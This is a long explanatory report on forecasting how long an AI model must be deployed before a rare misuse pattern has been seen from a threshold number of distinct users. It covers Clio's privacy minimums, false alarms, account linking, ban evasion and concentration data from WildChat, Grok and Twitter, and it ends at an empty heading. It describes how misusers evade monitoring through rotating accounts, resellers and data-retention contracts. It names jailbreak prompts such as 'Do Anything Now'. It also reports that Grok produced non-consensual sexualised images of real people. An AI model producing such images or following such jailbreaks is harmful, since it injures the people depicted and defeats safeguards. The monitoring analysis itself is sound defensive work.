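# Forecasting how long an AI model must be deployed before a rare kind of misuse has been seen from enough distinct users

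## Why monitoring waits for several distinct users, and what is to be forecast

Companies that run large AI models keep monitoring them for misuse after launch, such as spam, fraud, harassment and help with weapons, because no test beforehand can cover everything that millions of people will try. Often a company acts on a kind of misuse, or can see it in its own summaries, only after some minimum number of different users have shown it. The statistical models for predicting how long that takes come from other fields. Ecologists use them to predict how many new species further trapping will find, geneticists to predict how many variants remain undiscovered, and web companies to predict how many visitors an experiment will reach. No published study appears to have tested these models on the misuse of AI, where a few heavy users may account for most of the misuse.

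Suppose a company launches a model on 1 March. On 4 March someone starts using it to write fake medical invoices for insurance claims, and continues for weeks. Two other people try the same thing once or twice. The company's monitoring sorts conversations by topic and shows a topic to analysts only if at least five accounts appear in it. By 20 March the logs contain sixty conversations about fake invoices, but from only three accounts, so analysts have not been shown the topic. The task is to forecast when the fifth account will appear.

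A *pattern* is a defined kind of misuse that a conversation either shows or does not show. A *sighting* is one conversation that the monitoring flags as showing the pattern. The *threshold*, written k, is the number of distinct users who must have shown the pattern before it counts as seen. In the invoice case, k is five, and the sixty sightings come from only three distinct users.

### Privacy, evidence and enough data

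There are three separate reasons to set a threshold, and they do not all call for the same one.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says the minimums in Clio, its tool for studying usage, are there to protect privacy. According to the announcement, *Clio* (2024), topics that come up rarely "might be specific to individuals". A summary of one person's conversations still describes that person, even with the name removed. The number of people needed to protect privacy depends on the subject. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), narrowing a cluster about swimming to twenty real people matters much less than narrowing one about ending a romantic relationship to the same twenty.

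Reaching a threshold of several users can also be evidence that the pattern is more than one person's habit. One determined user can produce sixty conversations about almost anything, but five unconnected users suggest something that strangers find on their own, so the remedy changes from banning an account to repairing the model or its filters. This reasoning requires the users to be independent, which a count of accounts cannot guarantee. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes many accounts that asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together. Such a network would easily pass a five-account threshold even though it is in effect one misuser.

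The remaining reason is statistical, since a rate estimated from a handful of conversations is mostly noise. Anthropic's *Data Documentation*, which accompanies a release of usage figures from November 2025, lists a minimum of 200 conversations per country and 100 per region within a country. The file gives no reason for these minimums, which are separate from the privacy filtering, but the obvious one is to keep noisy percentages out of the tables. If 10% of a country's conversations have some feature, a random sample of 200 independent conversations estimates that share with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and a sample of 20 with an error of nearly 7. Two hundred conversations from three heavy users would not be independent, and would mostly reflect those users' habits rather than the country's.

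The forecaster should choose what to count based on the reason for the threshold. If the threshold is meant to protect privacy, the forecaster should count people who could be identified, and if it is meant to provide evidence, independent actors. For estimating a rate, the number of conversations also matters.

### How Clio applies its minimums

Clio, described by Tamkin and colleagues, is the best-documented system of this kind. Claude first reads each conversation in a sample and writes a short answer to a set question, such as what task the user wants done. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The standard k-means algorithm then groups the embeddings into k clusters (this k is unrelated to the threshold), and Claude writes a title and a description for each cluster. In research use, Clio discards every cluster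 with too few distinct accounts or too few conversations, and a further model check removes descriptions that contain private information.

In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) used Clio to match a million Claude conversations to a US government list of nearly 20,000 work tasks. They counted a task only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts, so a task with sixty conversations from only three accounts would have been excluded.

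The tool is now called Anthropic Insights, and outsiders have begun to use it. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. Before releasing the results, it gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify someone from the clusters. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. In response, Anthropic said in August 2026 that it plans to "raise these minimums substantially" in future studies, so that only a tool in extremely wide use could surface this way. It did not disclose the old or new minimums.

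That is a sensible privacy measure, but it can remove rare patterns from the results. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to meet the minimums, so a rare misuse can end up inside a broader cluster whose title does not mention it.

Anthropic can detect some misuse that involves fewer than k users. Tamkin and colleagues state that safety investigations run Clio without the minimums, and that a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* likewise distinguishes a safety version, which links back to accounts, from a research version, in which each insight must represent "a meaningful diversity of users and inputs". A forecast of the wait therefore applies to the research version and to everyone who depends on its output, including outside researchers and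 the public. It applies partly to Anthropic's enforcement staff, who receive aggregated data when a research run turns up violations. It also applies to any rule, at any company, that delays a response until several users have shown a pattern.

Monitoring should not wait for several distinct users if one successful attempt could kill many people. The right threshold is then one user, and the company needs tools other than Clio to find the attempt. Tamkin and colleagues themselves warn that Clio is a poor tool for finding rare events, even when one isolated case could do great harm.

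### Three questions about the wait

Let N(t) be the number of distinct users with at least one sighting by time t after launch. The *waiting time*, T_k, is the first moment at which N(t) reaches k. The wait is over by time t exactly when the count at time t is at least k, so

P(T_k ≤ t) = P(N(t) ≥ k).

A forecast of the count at every future date is therefore also a forecast of the wait. But "when will we have k users?" can mean several things, and the answers can differ greatly.

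**When will k users have shown the pattern?** This concerns what people do, whether or not anyone notices. It matters most for judging harm.

**When will the monitoring have flagged k users?** This time is T_k proper, and it usually comes after k users have actually offended, since monitoring rarely covers everything. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) describes telemetry that "continuously samples a slice of conversations every day". Suppose the slice is 5% and the flagging is perfect. A user with sixty offending conversations then has a 95% chance of being flagged at least once, compared with 5% for a user with only one. Sampling therefore mainly misses occasional users, who matter most to a count of distinct users. Wrong flags can make T_k come earlier. When Tamkin and colleagues checked clusters by hand, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong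 there. If k is five, one wrongly flagged account makes up a fifth of the required count.

The count may never reach k. Perhaps only three people will ever want fake medical invoices from this model, or the company will retire it first. The wait for five users, T_5, is then infinite. If there is any chance of this happening, the average wait is also infinite, so a forecast such as "about six weeks on average" is meaningless. A usable forecast gives the probability that the count reaches k by each date, and the probability that it never does.

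T_k as defined here is measured from launch, and the count includes every user seen since then. But the minimum in a Clio study applies to one sample from one period, and each study in the 2026 pilot drew its own sample. An account's appearance in an earlier sample therefore doesn't count toward the minimum in a later one.

### Users as species

A forecast needs a model of how sightings arise, and the simplest is the *Poisson process*. Each user produces sightings at random moments but at a steady average rate, λ, and the number in one week does not affect the number in the next. The chance of no sighting in a period of length t is e^(−λt), so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λt). A user who averages three sightings a week has a 95% chance of being seen at least once in the first week, while a user who averages one every eight weeks has a 12% chance. Real misuse is unlikely to be this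 steady, but the model gives a clear starting point.

Because users' rates differ, the model also needs a *distribution of personal rates*, which describes how many users have each value of λ. The problem resembles trapping animals to survey the species in a forest, with each user as a species, each day as a night of trapping, and each sighting as a captured animal. Common species are caught within a few nights, while rare ones take weeks and some are never caught. The *discovery curve* plots the number of distinct users seen so far against time. It climbs steeply at first because active users are seen early, then flattens because later sightings are mostly of users already seen.

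Suppose each of two groups has ten users and averages ten sightings a week in total. In the even group, every user averages one a week. In the uneven group, one user averages six a week, another averages three, and the other eight average one every eight weeks each. The table gives the expected number of distinct users seen in each group.

| Weeks since launch | Even group | Uneven group |
|---|---|---|
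| 1 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 9.8 | 5.1 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| 12 | 10.0 | 8.2 |

With k at five, the even group takes four and a half days on average to reach the threshold. The uneven group takes about three and a half weeks, more than five times as long, although sightings arrive at the same rate in both groups. By then, monitoring has collected around 35 sightings from the uneven group, about 31 of them from two people. The total volume of sightings, which is the number a company is most likely to have on a dashboard, is therefore almost no help in predicting the wait.

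The wait also varies widely around its average. In the uneven group, the fifth user has about a one-in-four chance of appearing within two weeks and about a one-in-nine chance of taking more than six weeks. This variation comes from chance alone, even with every user's rate known exactly. In practice, a forecaster also has to estimate those rates.

Changes to the monitoring rules can lengthen the wait by different factors in the two groups. If the company raises k from five to nine, the average wait roughly triples in the even group, from four and a half days to about two weeks, and roughly quadruples in the uneven group, from three and a half weeks to nearly fourteen. If the company keeps k at five but restarts the count every Monday, only about one week in eighteen will include sightings from five different users in the uneven group. If the company monitors a random twentieth of all conversations,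 every user's rate of sightings falls to a twentieth and the wait becomes exactly twenty times as long, so the uneven group's wait grows from three and a half weeks to well over a year.

The early part of the curve is also misleading, in both directions. In the uneven group, the second distinct user appears after about two days on average. A straight line through that point would put the fifth at about five days, but the true average is 24. After a week, seven of the ten users are still unseen, yet a forecaster could easily conclude that nearly all of them had appeared, because new users now arrive at about one a week instead of ten. The forecaster has seen only two busy accounts and perhaps a single instance of misuse from a third, and the log could look the same whether seven more quiet misusers remained or none.

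## Turning usage logs into a count of distinct users

The forecaster starts with a log of conversations, some of which the monitoring has flagged, and turns it into two tables. The first gives the number of *first sightings* on each day since launch, where a user's first sighting is the first time the monitoring flags them for the pattern. The second gives the number of users with exactly one sighting, exactly two, and so on. In the invoice example, suppose the monitoring scans 100 million conversations a day, all sixty flags are correct and each account belongs to a different person. On 20 March the tables might look like this, with the first table showing only days that had a first sighting.

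| Date | Conversations scanned since launch | First sightings | Distinct users so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 400 million | 1 | 1 |
| 9 March | 900 million | 1 | 2 |
| 17 March | 1.7 billion | 1 | 3 |

| Sightings per user | Number of users |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 57 | 1 |

The first table gives the discovery curve, and the second shows how concentrated the misuse is. A short database query can produce both. Deciding which flags are real and which accounts belong to the same person is harder, and errors in those decisions can change the forecast from "never" to "this week".

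### Defining the pattern and choosing a classifier

Before anyone starts counting, the written definition has to settle whether to include borderline cases, such as a fake invoice made as a film prop or a request the model refuses. A company that wants to know how many people attempt the misuse should count refused requests, while one that wants to measure harm should probably leave them out.

The definition of the misuse should stay fixed once counting starts. If the company widens it in week three, the count jumps because it now includes people who may have been doing the same thing since week one. A new classifier or model version can have a similar effect. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim about an AI system's reliability needs a failure definition, stated operating conditions and evidence, and that old evidence may lapse when a model,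 prompt or tool changes. The company should therefore record the classifier and model version behind each flag. If the classifier changes, the company should run the new one over the old logs, or restart the count if it no longer has them.

Some misuse doesn't fit this scheme, because no single conversation or account shows it. The search-engine spam found with Clio is one example, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes another. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, and Anthropic forbids competitors to do this with Claude. A typical prompt asks for expert data analysis, and becomes suspicious only when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times. Here the company has to count networks of accounts.

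Patterns that a single conversation can show are best counted with a classifier that has fixed categories, which Anthropic's guidance for outside researchers recommends for measuring how common something is. Clio's clusters are a poor basis for a count because, according to the guidance, two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and each conversation goes into only one cluster although roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics. A request for a fake invoice in the middle of a long chat about taxes could easily end up under taxes. One of the classifier's categories should be "nothing notable", since Claude will otherwise find a problem in every conversation.

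According to the same guidance, Clio's prompts favour recall (the share of real cases that the tool catches) over precision (the share of its flags that are right). That suits a search for unknown harms, where a person will look at the results anyway, but it works badly for counting distinct users, for reasons given below.

### Recording exposure

*Exposure* is the amount of use during which the monitoring could have caught the pattern. The forecaster can measure it in conversations or in user-days, where one user-day is one user active on one day. Suppose monitoring finds five new users with the pattern in the first week and eight in the second, while the number of conversations rises from 500 million to 1 billion. The weekly count of new users has risen by 60%, but the rate has fallen from 1 to 0.8 per 100 million conversations.

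The reports that US regulators collect on automated-vehicle crashes have the same problem. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that several reports can describe the same crash, and that a fleet that drives more miles will have more crashes to report even if it is no less safe. Pan and colleagues find that exposure (how much a system was used) is rarely available for records of AI failures, "so counts are not rates". They suggest task-hours or calls to software tools as possible denominators.

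Recording both conversations and active users is useful because it shows whether traffic grew from more customers or from more use by the same customers. If the number of customers doubles, the number of potential misusers probably about doubles too. If the same customers use the model twice as much, the number of potential misusers stays the same and monitoring finds them sooner. A forecast that treats the second case like the first will predict too many new misusers later on.

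Exposure should include only conversations that the monitoring read, since it may read only a sample or have no access to some accounts. Tamkin and colleagues exclude certain customers from their analysis, among them trusted organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic to retain their data. Misusers can hide their activity behind such contracts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform for life scientists in countries where Claude is unavailable, which sent its traffic through a service with such a contract to conceal the content. Neither a count from the logs nor a forecast based on it can cover such users.

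### How false alarms fill the count

Suppose a model handles 100 million conversations a day and a very accurate classifier wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in every 10 million. The classifier will still produce about ten false alarms a day. With tens of millions of users, two false alarms will rarely involve the same person, so they add about ten innocent users to the count each day. The count would therefore reach a threshold of 50 users in about five days even if nobody had misused the model.

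Suppose that twenty people also produce 1,000 genuine sightings in the same five days, most of them from a few heavy users. Of the 1,050 flagged conversations, 95% are now genuine, but only 29% of the 70 flagged users are. The fifty mistakes add only 5% to the number of sightings, because real misusers repeat themselves, but they more than triple the number of users, because each mistake flags a different user.

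A quality check can easily miss this problem. An analyst who samples flagged conversations at random will get mostly heavy users' conversations, find that the classifier is right 95% of the time, and trust a count in which most of the people are innocent. The analyst should sample flagged users at random instead.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) works out the error for conversations or other pieces of content. Let θ be the true share that breaks the rule, r the classifier's recall and f its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless items it flags. The measured share is then rθ + f(1 − θ), and its relative error is

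f/θ − (1 − r + f).

When θ is very small, the term f/θ dominates, so false alarms matter more than missed cases. In the example, θ is two in a million and f/θ is 5%. The corresponding ratio for users is 250% (50 false to 20 real).

With c conversations a day and a false-alarm rate of f per conversation, false alarms alone reach a threshold of k users after about k/(fc) days. A company with 100 million conversations a day would need a false-alarm rate below about one in 37 billion to keep the expected number of innocent people in the count below one over a year. It could not verify such a rate by testing. Even to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10 million, it would have to run the classifier on 30 million conversations known to be harmless without a false alarm.

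Random false alarms also distort the table of sightings per user, because nearly all of them create *singletons*, users with exactly one sighting. If eight of the twenty real misusers were singletons, the table would show 58 singletons. Some forecasting methods estimate the number of unseen users from the number of singletons, so they would greatly overestimate how many misusers remain unseen.

A company might therefore count only users with at least two sightings. This removes nearly all the random errors, but it also removes real misusers who tried only once, and they are often the people who bring the count up to the threshold. It does little about systematic errors, because a classifier can wrongly flag the same harmless activity every time a user does it. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged whole groups of harmless conversations, including requests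 for help with a résumé, programming questions that touched on security, and discussions of combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. Someone who plays the game every week can be wrongly flagged every week, and would still be counted as a misuser.

### Confirming flags and correcting the count

The best remedy is to have a person confirm at least one sighting from each user before counting that user. In the example, this means checking 14 users a day, which is very little work. Large companies already do something similar before they ban people. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, and users can appeal the decision.

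Reviewers make mistakes too, especially with borderline material. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* notes that the classifier's false alarms are usually borderline and rarely harmless content. If reviewers wrongly confirm one false alarm in twenty, the count gains one innocent person every two days instead of ten a day. False alarms alone then reach a threshold of 50 after 100 days instead of five days, but they still reach a threshold of five in ten days.

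A user's first sighting should be dated to the conversation, even if the reviewer reads it a week later. If the reviewer rejects a user's first flag and confirms a later one, the later conversation becomes the first sighting. Some users from the past few days will still be awaiting review, so the end of the discovery curve is too low, and a forecaster who doesn't correct for this will think that discoveries are slowing down. A successful appeal should remove the sighting from both tables, and the user too if no other confirmed sighting remains.

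Sometimes there are too many flags to review, or privacy rules forbid it. The company can then correct the total for a known false-alarm rate. For the share of conversations, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* uses the Rogan–Gladen correction, a standard formula from medical testing. If p is the measured share, the corrected share is

(p − f)/(r − f),

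with f estimated from hand-checked examples collected in the same period. A rough equivalent for distinct users is to multiply the false-alarm rate by the exposure and subtract the result from the count. In the example, 500 million conversations at one false alarm per 10 million give 50 expected false users, and 70 − 50 leaves 20.

This correction is unreliable when most flagged users are innocent. The number of falsely flagged users can vary by about seven in either direction by chance, and a small error in f has a larger effect. If the true rate is one in 7 million, the expected number of falsely flagged users is 71, so the company should see about 70 flagged users even with no misuse. Telling these two rates apart would take a test on hundreds of millions of harmless conversations. Reviewing a random half of the flagged users takes far less work and gives a direct estimate of how many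 are genuine.

Missed cases lower the count. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. Random misses work like sampling and mainly hide occasional users, but misses are often not random. The same classifiers frequently failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, so a person who only asked for translations might never have been flagged, however often they returned. Finding such users requires searching the unflagged conversations, starting with topics close to the misuse pattern.

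### Accounts and people

Even with perfect flags, the log identifies only accounts, and one person can open many. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes what appeared to be a single Russian-speaking operator who used ChatGPT to develop malware. The operator signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned it and opened another. In a table of sightings per user, this operator would appear as many users with one sighting each. If the monitoring flags every conversation, the operator alone would reach any threshold of k distinct users after k conversations.

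Companies can do the same on a much larger scale. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to distillation by just three Chinese AI developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In its September report, Anthropic added that another Chinese developer, Zhipu, rotated through 273 accounts in ten days.

Shared accounts have the opposite effect, because several people are counted as one user. Anthropic investigated an account that had produced a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, only one of whom had written the application. If all of them had shown the same pattern, the count would still have risen by only one. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), from the security company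 Okta, describes a service called Poison Claude that sold cheap access by hoarding promotional credits. A configuration error revealed that the service had nearly 900 active users.

Both errors can occur in the same network. Anthropic found that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days. One customer's requests may have gone through several accounts, and one account may have carried requests from several customers, so there could be many more or many fewer people than accounts. Stolen accounts also distort the count. Kirk examined data stolen from 5,871 infected computers and found thousands of valid session tokens for major technology and AI services. These tokens let a thief use someone's account without a password. If one thief works through five stolen accounts, counting accounts would wrongly identify the five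 victims as misusers.

### Linking accounts

Companies look for accounts run by the same person or group. Anthropic linked the distillation accounts through their IP addresses, request details, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Linking accounts can change both tables substantially.

Suppose twelve accounts have shown a pattern of misuse, which seems to meet a threshold of ten distinct users. Nine accounts have one sighting each, and the others have 2, 6 and 30. Investigators then discover that eight of the nine accounts with one sighting used the same payment card. If those eight belong to one operator, there are only five distinct users, with 1, 2, 6, 8 and 30 sightings. The share of users with one sighting falls from 75% to 20%, so the misuse looks far more concentrated. Only the earliest of the operator's eight sightings still counts as a new user on the discovery curve.

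Unlike a count of accounts, a count of distinct users can fall, because investigators may discover that accounts they had counted separately belong to the same person. A company may therefore learn in June that it has not yet reached a threshold it thought it had passed in May. Investigators have also had months to link accounts from a pattern's first weeks but only days to link the latest ones, so the curve may seem to steepen at the end only because nobody has linked the new accounts yet. To test a forecast fairly, the company should save the links as they stood when it made the forecast.

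Linking accounts can also wrongly combine unconnected people. Students at one university may share an internet address, and customers of one reseller may share a payment method, without knowing each other. Even a correct link can hide people the company wants to count. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a coordinated network that probably operated around Poipet, in Cambodia. Its users posed as romantic partners, investment experts and police officers, and some conversations suggested that traffickers had forced workers to take part. The network counts as one user when the company wants to know whether unconnected people think of the same kind of fraud, but as many when it wants to estimate how many people use the model to commit fraud. Where the links are doubtful, the forecaster should run the forecast both with and without them.

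### What bans do to the data

The person in the invoice example produced 57 sightings between 4 and 20 March. If the company had banned the account after two days, there would have been about seven, and the heaviest user's share of all sightings would have been 70% instead of 95%, even though nobody's inclination to misuse the model had changed. If the company banned every user at the first sighting, and the bans held, each user would have exactly one sighting and the table of sightings per user could not be used to measure concentration.

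The first sighting, however, would still be on 4 March, because a ban comes after the event that triggers it. First-sighting data are therefore safer for fitting a forecasting model when a company enforces its rules quickly, and some models need no other data. A forecaster who wants to use repeat sightings should record the date of each ban and divide the user's number of sightings by the time before the ban, although this tends to overstate the rates of users banned because of an unusually busy start.

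Banning a user for one kind of misuse can still prevent a first sighting of another kind from that user. Someone banned on 3 March for writing phishing emails will not be there on 10 March to try making fake invoices. If the company later becomes more lenient about phishing, the count of new users making fake invoices may rise for that reason alone.

The larger problem is that banned people come back. In its 2025 report, OpenAI says it believes a Philippine influence operation it had banned tried several times to return. The report also describes the reappearance of a probably Iranian operation that OpenAI had disrupted the previous August. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the life-science platform in May 2026, the operator regained access within days and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent Alibaba accounts,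 Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

A banned operator who returns under a new account can be counted again as a new user. Suppose the company bans one persistent operator as soon as each account is flagged, and the operator is back and flagged under a new account three days after each ban. The fifth "distinct user" then appears 12 days after the first. Without bans, the operator would have stayed on one account and been counted once, so in this case faster enforcement inflates the count faster. On the discovery curve, the repeat sightings look like a steady, endless supply of new misusers.

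Companies try to catch these returns, but they miss some. In a letter to the Canadian government, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had banned the perpetrator of the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in June 2025. OpenAI has a system for detecting repeat offenders, but it found the perpetrator's second account only after the name became public. A forecaster should therefore check each new first sighting against previously banned accounts and merge those that match, while assuming that some returns remain in the data. To see how much these matter, the forecaster can repeat the forecast without any account that opened shortly after a ban for the same pattern. If the forecast date for the fifth user then moves from April to August, the forecaster's company will learn more from investigating those accounts than from refining its statistical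 model.

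## How misuse is spread across users and over time

The earlier example, in which two of ten users produced nearly all the sightings, was hypothetical. Outsiders can only partly check whether real misuse is that concentrated, because only the companies have the complete logs. The best public figures come from a large collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share and from the social network X, where anyone can see people ask the chatbot Grok for images.

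### Heavy users in chatbot logs

The shared conversations, known as WildChat, come from a website that gave people free access to OpenAI's models without a login if they let researchers publish what they wrote. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied 573,453 English conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They used a language model to find requests for fiction and checked its results against their own reading of 300 conversations. Fiction requests made up 34% of the conversations (195,271), and 2% of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of those conversations. When the researchers kept only one conversation per user, fiction's share fell to 7.1%.

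There were an estimated 10,082 users, apparently counting only those who asked for fiction. If so, the top 2% is about 200 people, who averaged more than 770 fiction conversations each. According to Outlook Respawn's *Study Finds AI Fiction is Dominated by Power Users* (2026), one user spent several months sending thousands of near-identical prompts in which the same video-game character goes into labour in a school clubroom.

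However, the 80% figure covers all fiction, and writing fiction is not in itself misuse. About 27% of the fiction conversations were sexually explicit, which some companies would prohibit. Fiction is also probably more concentrated among a few users than many kinds of misuse are, because people who enjoy a story can always want another version of it, while someone who needs a fake invoice may need only one. Misuse that earns money by volume, such as spam, could be at least as concentrated as fiction.

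WildChat's users are also unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared them with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat as a whole looked most like Copilot's heaviest users. Copilot use was uneven too, with most people using it on only a few days and a few using it on very many. So some unevenness is probably normal for chatbots, but WildChat is a poor guide to how much.

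WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled internet address, so its user counts can be too high or too low. According to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a later and larger release has over 2.6 million users, nearly 95% of whom had just one conversation. The remaining roughly 5% account for nearly half of all conversations. But Hicke and Tomlinson found that huge spikes late in the data came from automated requests with identical templates, sent from many addresses. One program that keeps changing its address can look like thousands of people who each tried the chatbot once.

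A shared address can make many users look like one. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 addresses because they probably belonged to shared networks. These were 0.2% of the addresses in their data but had 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. If these were offices and universities, ranking users by address would have wrongly treated each one as a single, extremely heavy user.

WildChat also contains *jailbreak prompts*, which are closer to misuse. These are texts meant to trick a model into producing what its developer trained it to refuse, and people share successful ones online. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, counted how often the seven most prominent ones appeared and how many users sent them. The last column here is the ratio of the two counts.

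| Jailbreak prompt | Occurrences | Users | Occurrences per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 |

Narotica appeared 67% more often than Do Anything Now but had only 40% as many users, so ranking them by volume would give the wrong order for number of users. The average number of appearances per user also differs by a factor of four among prompts with similar purposes on the same website. A forecaster therefore cannot safely assume that the concentration measured for one pattern holds for another.

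### Sexualised images on X

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) appears to have the most detailed per-user figures on AI misuse. It covers sexualised images of real people that users asked Grok to make on X, apparently without the person's consent. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, the researchers loaded Grok's public replies page at random moments and saved the latest conversations, about 60,000 a day. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve and analyse 50,041. A model that reads both text and images flagged 2,643 conversations. A human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 of these the user had asked for such an image and Grok had produced it, although in 57 of the confirmed cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

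The cases came from 839 users, 4.2% of the 19,998 who had requested any image. The published totals are enough to divide these users into three groups.

| Group | Users | Cases | Cases per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | 669 | 669 | 1 |
| Two or more cases, outside the top nine | 161 | 548 | 3.4 |
| Nine most active users | 9 | 309 | 34.3 |
| Total | 839 | 1,526 | 1.8 |

At least 124 users are needed to account for more than half of the misuse, so a few heavy users did not produce most of it. Nine users produced a fifth of it, and the 170 repeat users, who are a fifth of everyone involved, produced 56%. The totals also imply that the top 2% of users produced between 22% and 36% of the cases, compared with over 80% for fiction in WildChat.

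The comparison is only rough. Fontana and colleagues collected a sample over 37 days, so someone with a single case in the data may have made twenty such images. X had also limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers in January, which probably kept out many people who would have tried it once. The study counts only successful requests, so it leaves out anyone Grok always refused.

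### Three ways to measure concentration

The **share of the top 1%** is the fraction of all sightings that come from the most active 1% of users. It depends heavily on who counts as a user. In the Grok data, the top 1% of users with at least one sighting is nine people, who account for 309 of the 1,526 sightings, or 20%. The top 1% of everyone who requested an image is 200 people, and their share is 58%. This larger group includes all 170 users with more than one sighting and 30 of those with exactly one. A published "top 1%" figure therefore means little without the size of the group.

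The share of misuse that comes from the heaviest one percent of users is a useless measure for a pattern with few known users. Only three people are known to be making fake invoices, and one percent of three is less than one person, so the forecaster can only report the heaviest user's share.

The **share of singletons** is the number of users seen exactly once divided by the number of users seen, here 669/839, or 80%. If all users had the same rate and those seen averaged 1.8 cases each, only about 47% would be singletons. This measure bears most directly on the wait for k users, because the 669 singletons produced fewer than half of the cases but make up four fifths of the distinct users. The share depends on exposure and usually falls as monitoring continues and some singletons are seen again.

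**Variance against mean.** If users all produce sightings at the same steady rate, the number per user follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A variance well above the mean therefore suggests that rates differ. The calculation should include users with no sightings, so for Grok it covers all 19,998 people who requested images. Their mean is 1,526/19,998, or 0.076. The totals do not give each user's exact count, but treating everyone in a group as identical gives the lowest possible variance:

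(669 × 1² + 161 × 3.4² + 9 × 34.3²)/19,998 − 0.076² ≈ 0.65.

The variance is at least eight and a half times the mean, mostly because of the nine most active users. Without them, the lowest possible ratio falls to about two. If a forecaster fits a model by matching the variance, these nine people therefore largely determine what the model assumes about everyone else, including the occasional users on whom the length of the wait depends.

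The ratio also increases with exposure. If personal rates have mean m and variance v, and each user is exposed for a period E, then

variance/mean = 1 + E(v/m).

A three-month log will give a higher ratio than a two-week pilot even if nobody's behaviour changes. Monitoring only a twentieth of conversations lowers the ratio, reducing its excess over 1 to a twentieth of what full monitoring would give. To compare logs of different lengths, the forecaster can subtract 1 from the ratio and divide by the mean number of sightings, which gives v/m², a quantity that doesn't depend on E. For the Grok data this is at least 99, so the standard deviation of the personal rates is at least about ten times their mean. Most of the people who requested images had no confirmed case, and a few had dozens.

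Even with such uneven rates, requiring five distinct users would have caused almost no delay. The sample contained about 23 new users a day on average, so the fifth would typically have appeared within hours. How unevenly sightings are spread across users matters much more for a pattern that only a few dozen people will ever show, and there appears to be no published table of sightings per user for a pattern that rare.

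### Evidence that misuse can be widely spread

By contrast, Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021), in *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, concluded that toxicity, meaning rude and disrespectful tweets, was "dispersed across many low to moderately toxic users". They collected 1.18 million conversations, with 4.4 million users, prompted by five large news outlets and by candidates in the 2018 US midterm elections, and used software to label each tweet as toxic or not. They then grouped users by how many toxic tweets they had posted, in ranges that widened logarithmically, and calculated each group's share of all toxic tweets. The groups of moderately toxic users contributed the most, at 15% to 18% each.

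This is good evidence against blaming a handful of extreme accounts. But users still varied, since Saveski and colleagues also found that the number of toxic tweets per user had a long tail. The moderately toxic groups had fewer members than the least toxic ones but produced more toxic tweets, because each member posted more.

Rudeness is also much more common than most things AI companies monitor for. Over 40% of the users posted at least one toxic tweet, ten times the share of Grok image requesters with a confirmed case. This is partly because insults take no planning and nearly anyone can lose their temper, while few people ever want a fake medical invoice. Classifier errors may also have made toxicity look more dispersed, by wrongly flagging single tweets from ordinary users. The classifier agreed with human annotators on 82% of test tweets. Stricter cut-offs gave the same pattern, so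 errors are unlikely to explain the whole result.

Saveski and colleagues found that the most active users had a lower proportion of toxic tweets than moderately active users. A company therefore can't use overall activity as a stand-in for misuse, because its heaviest users may be programmers who never break a rule.

### What company threat reports can show

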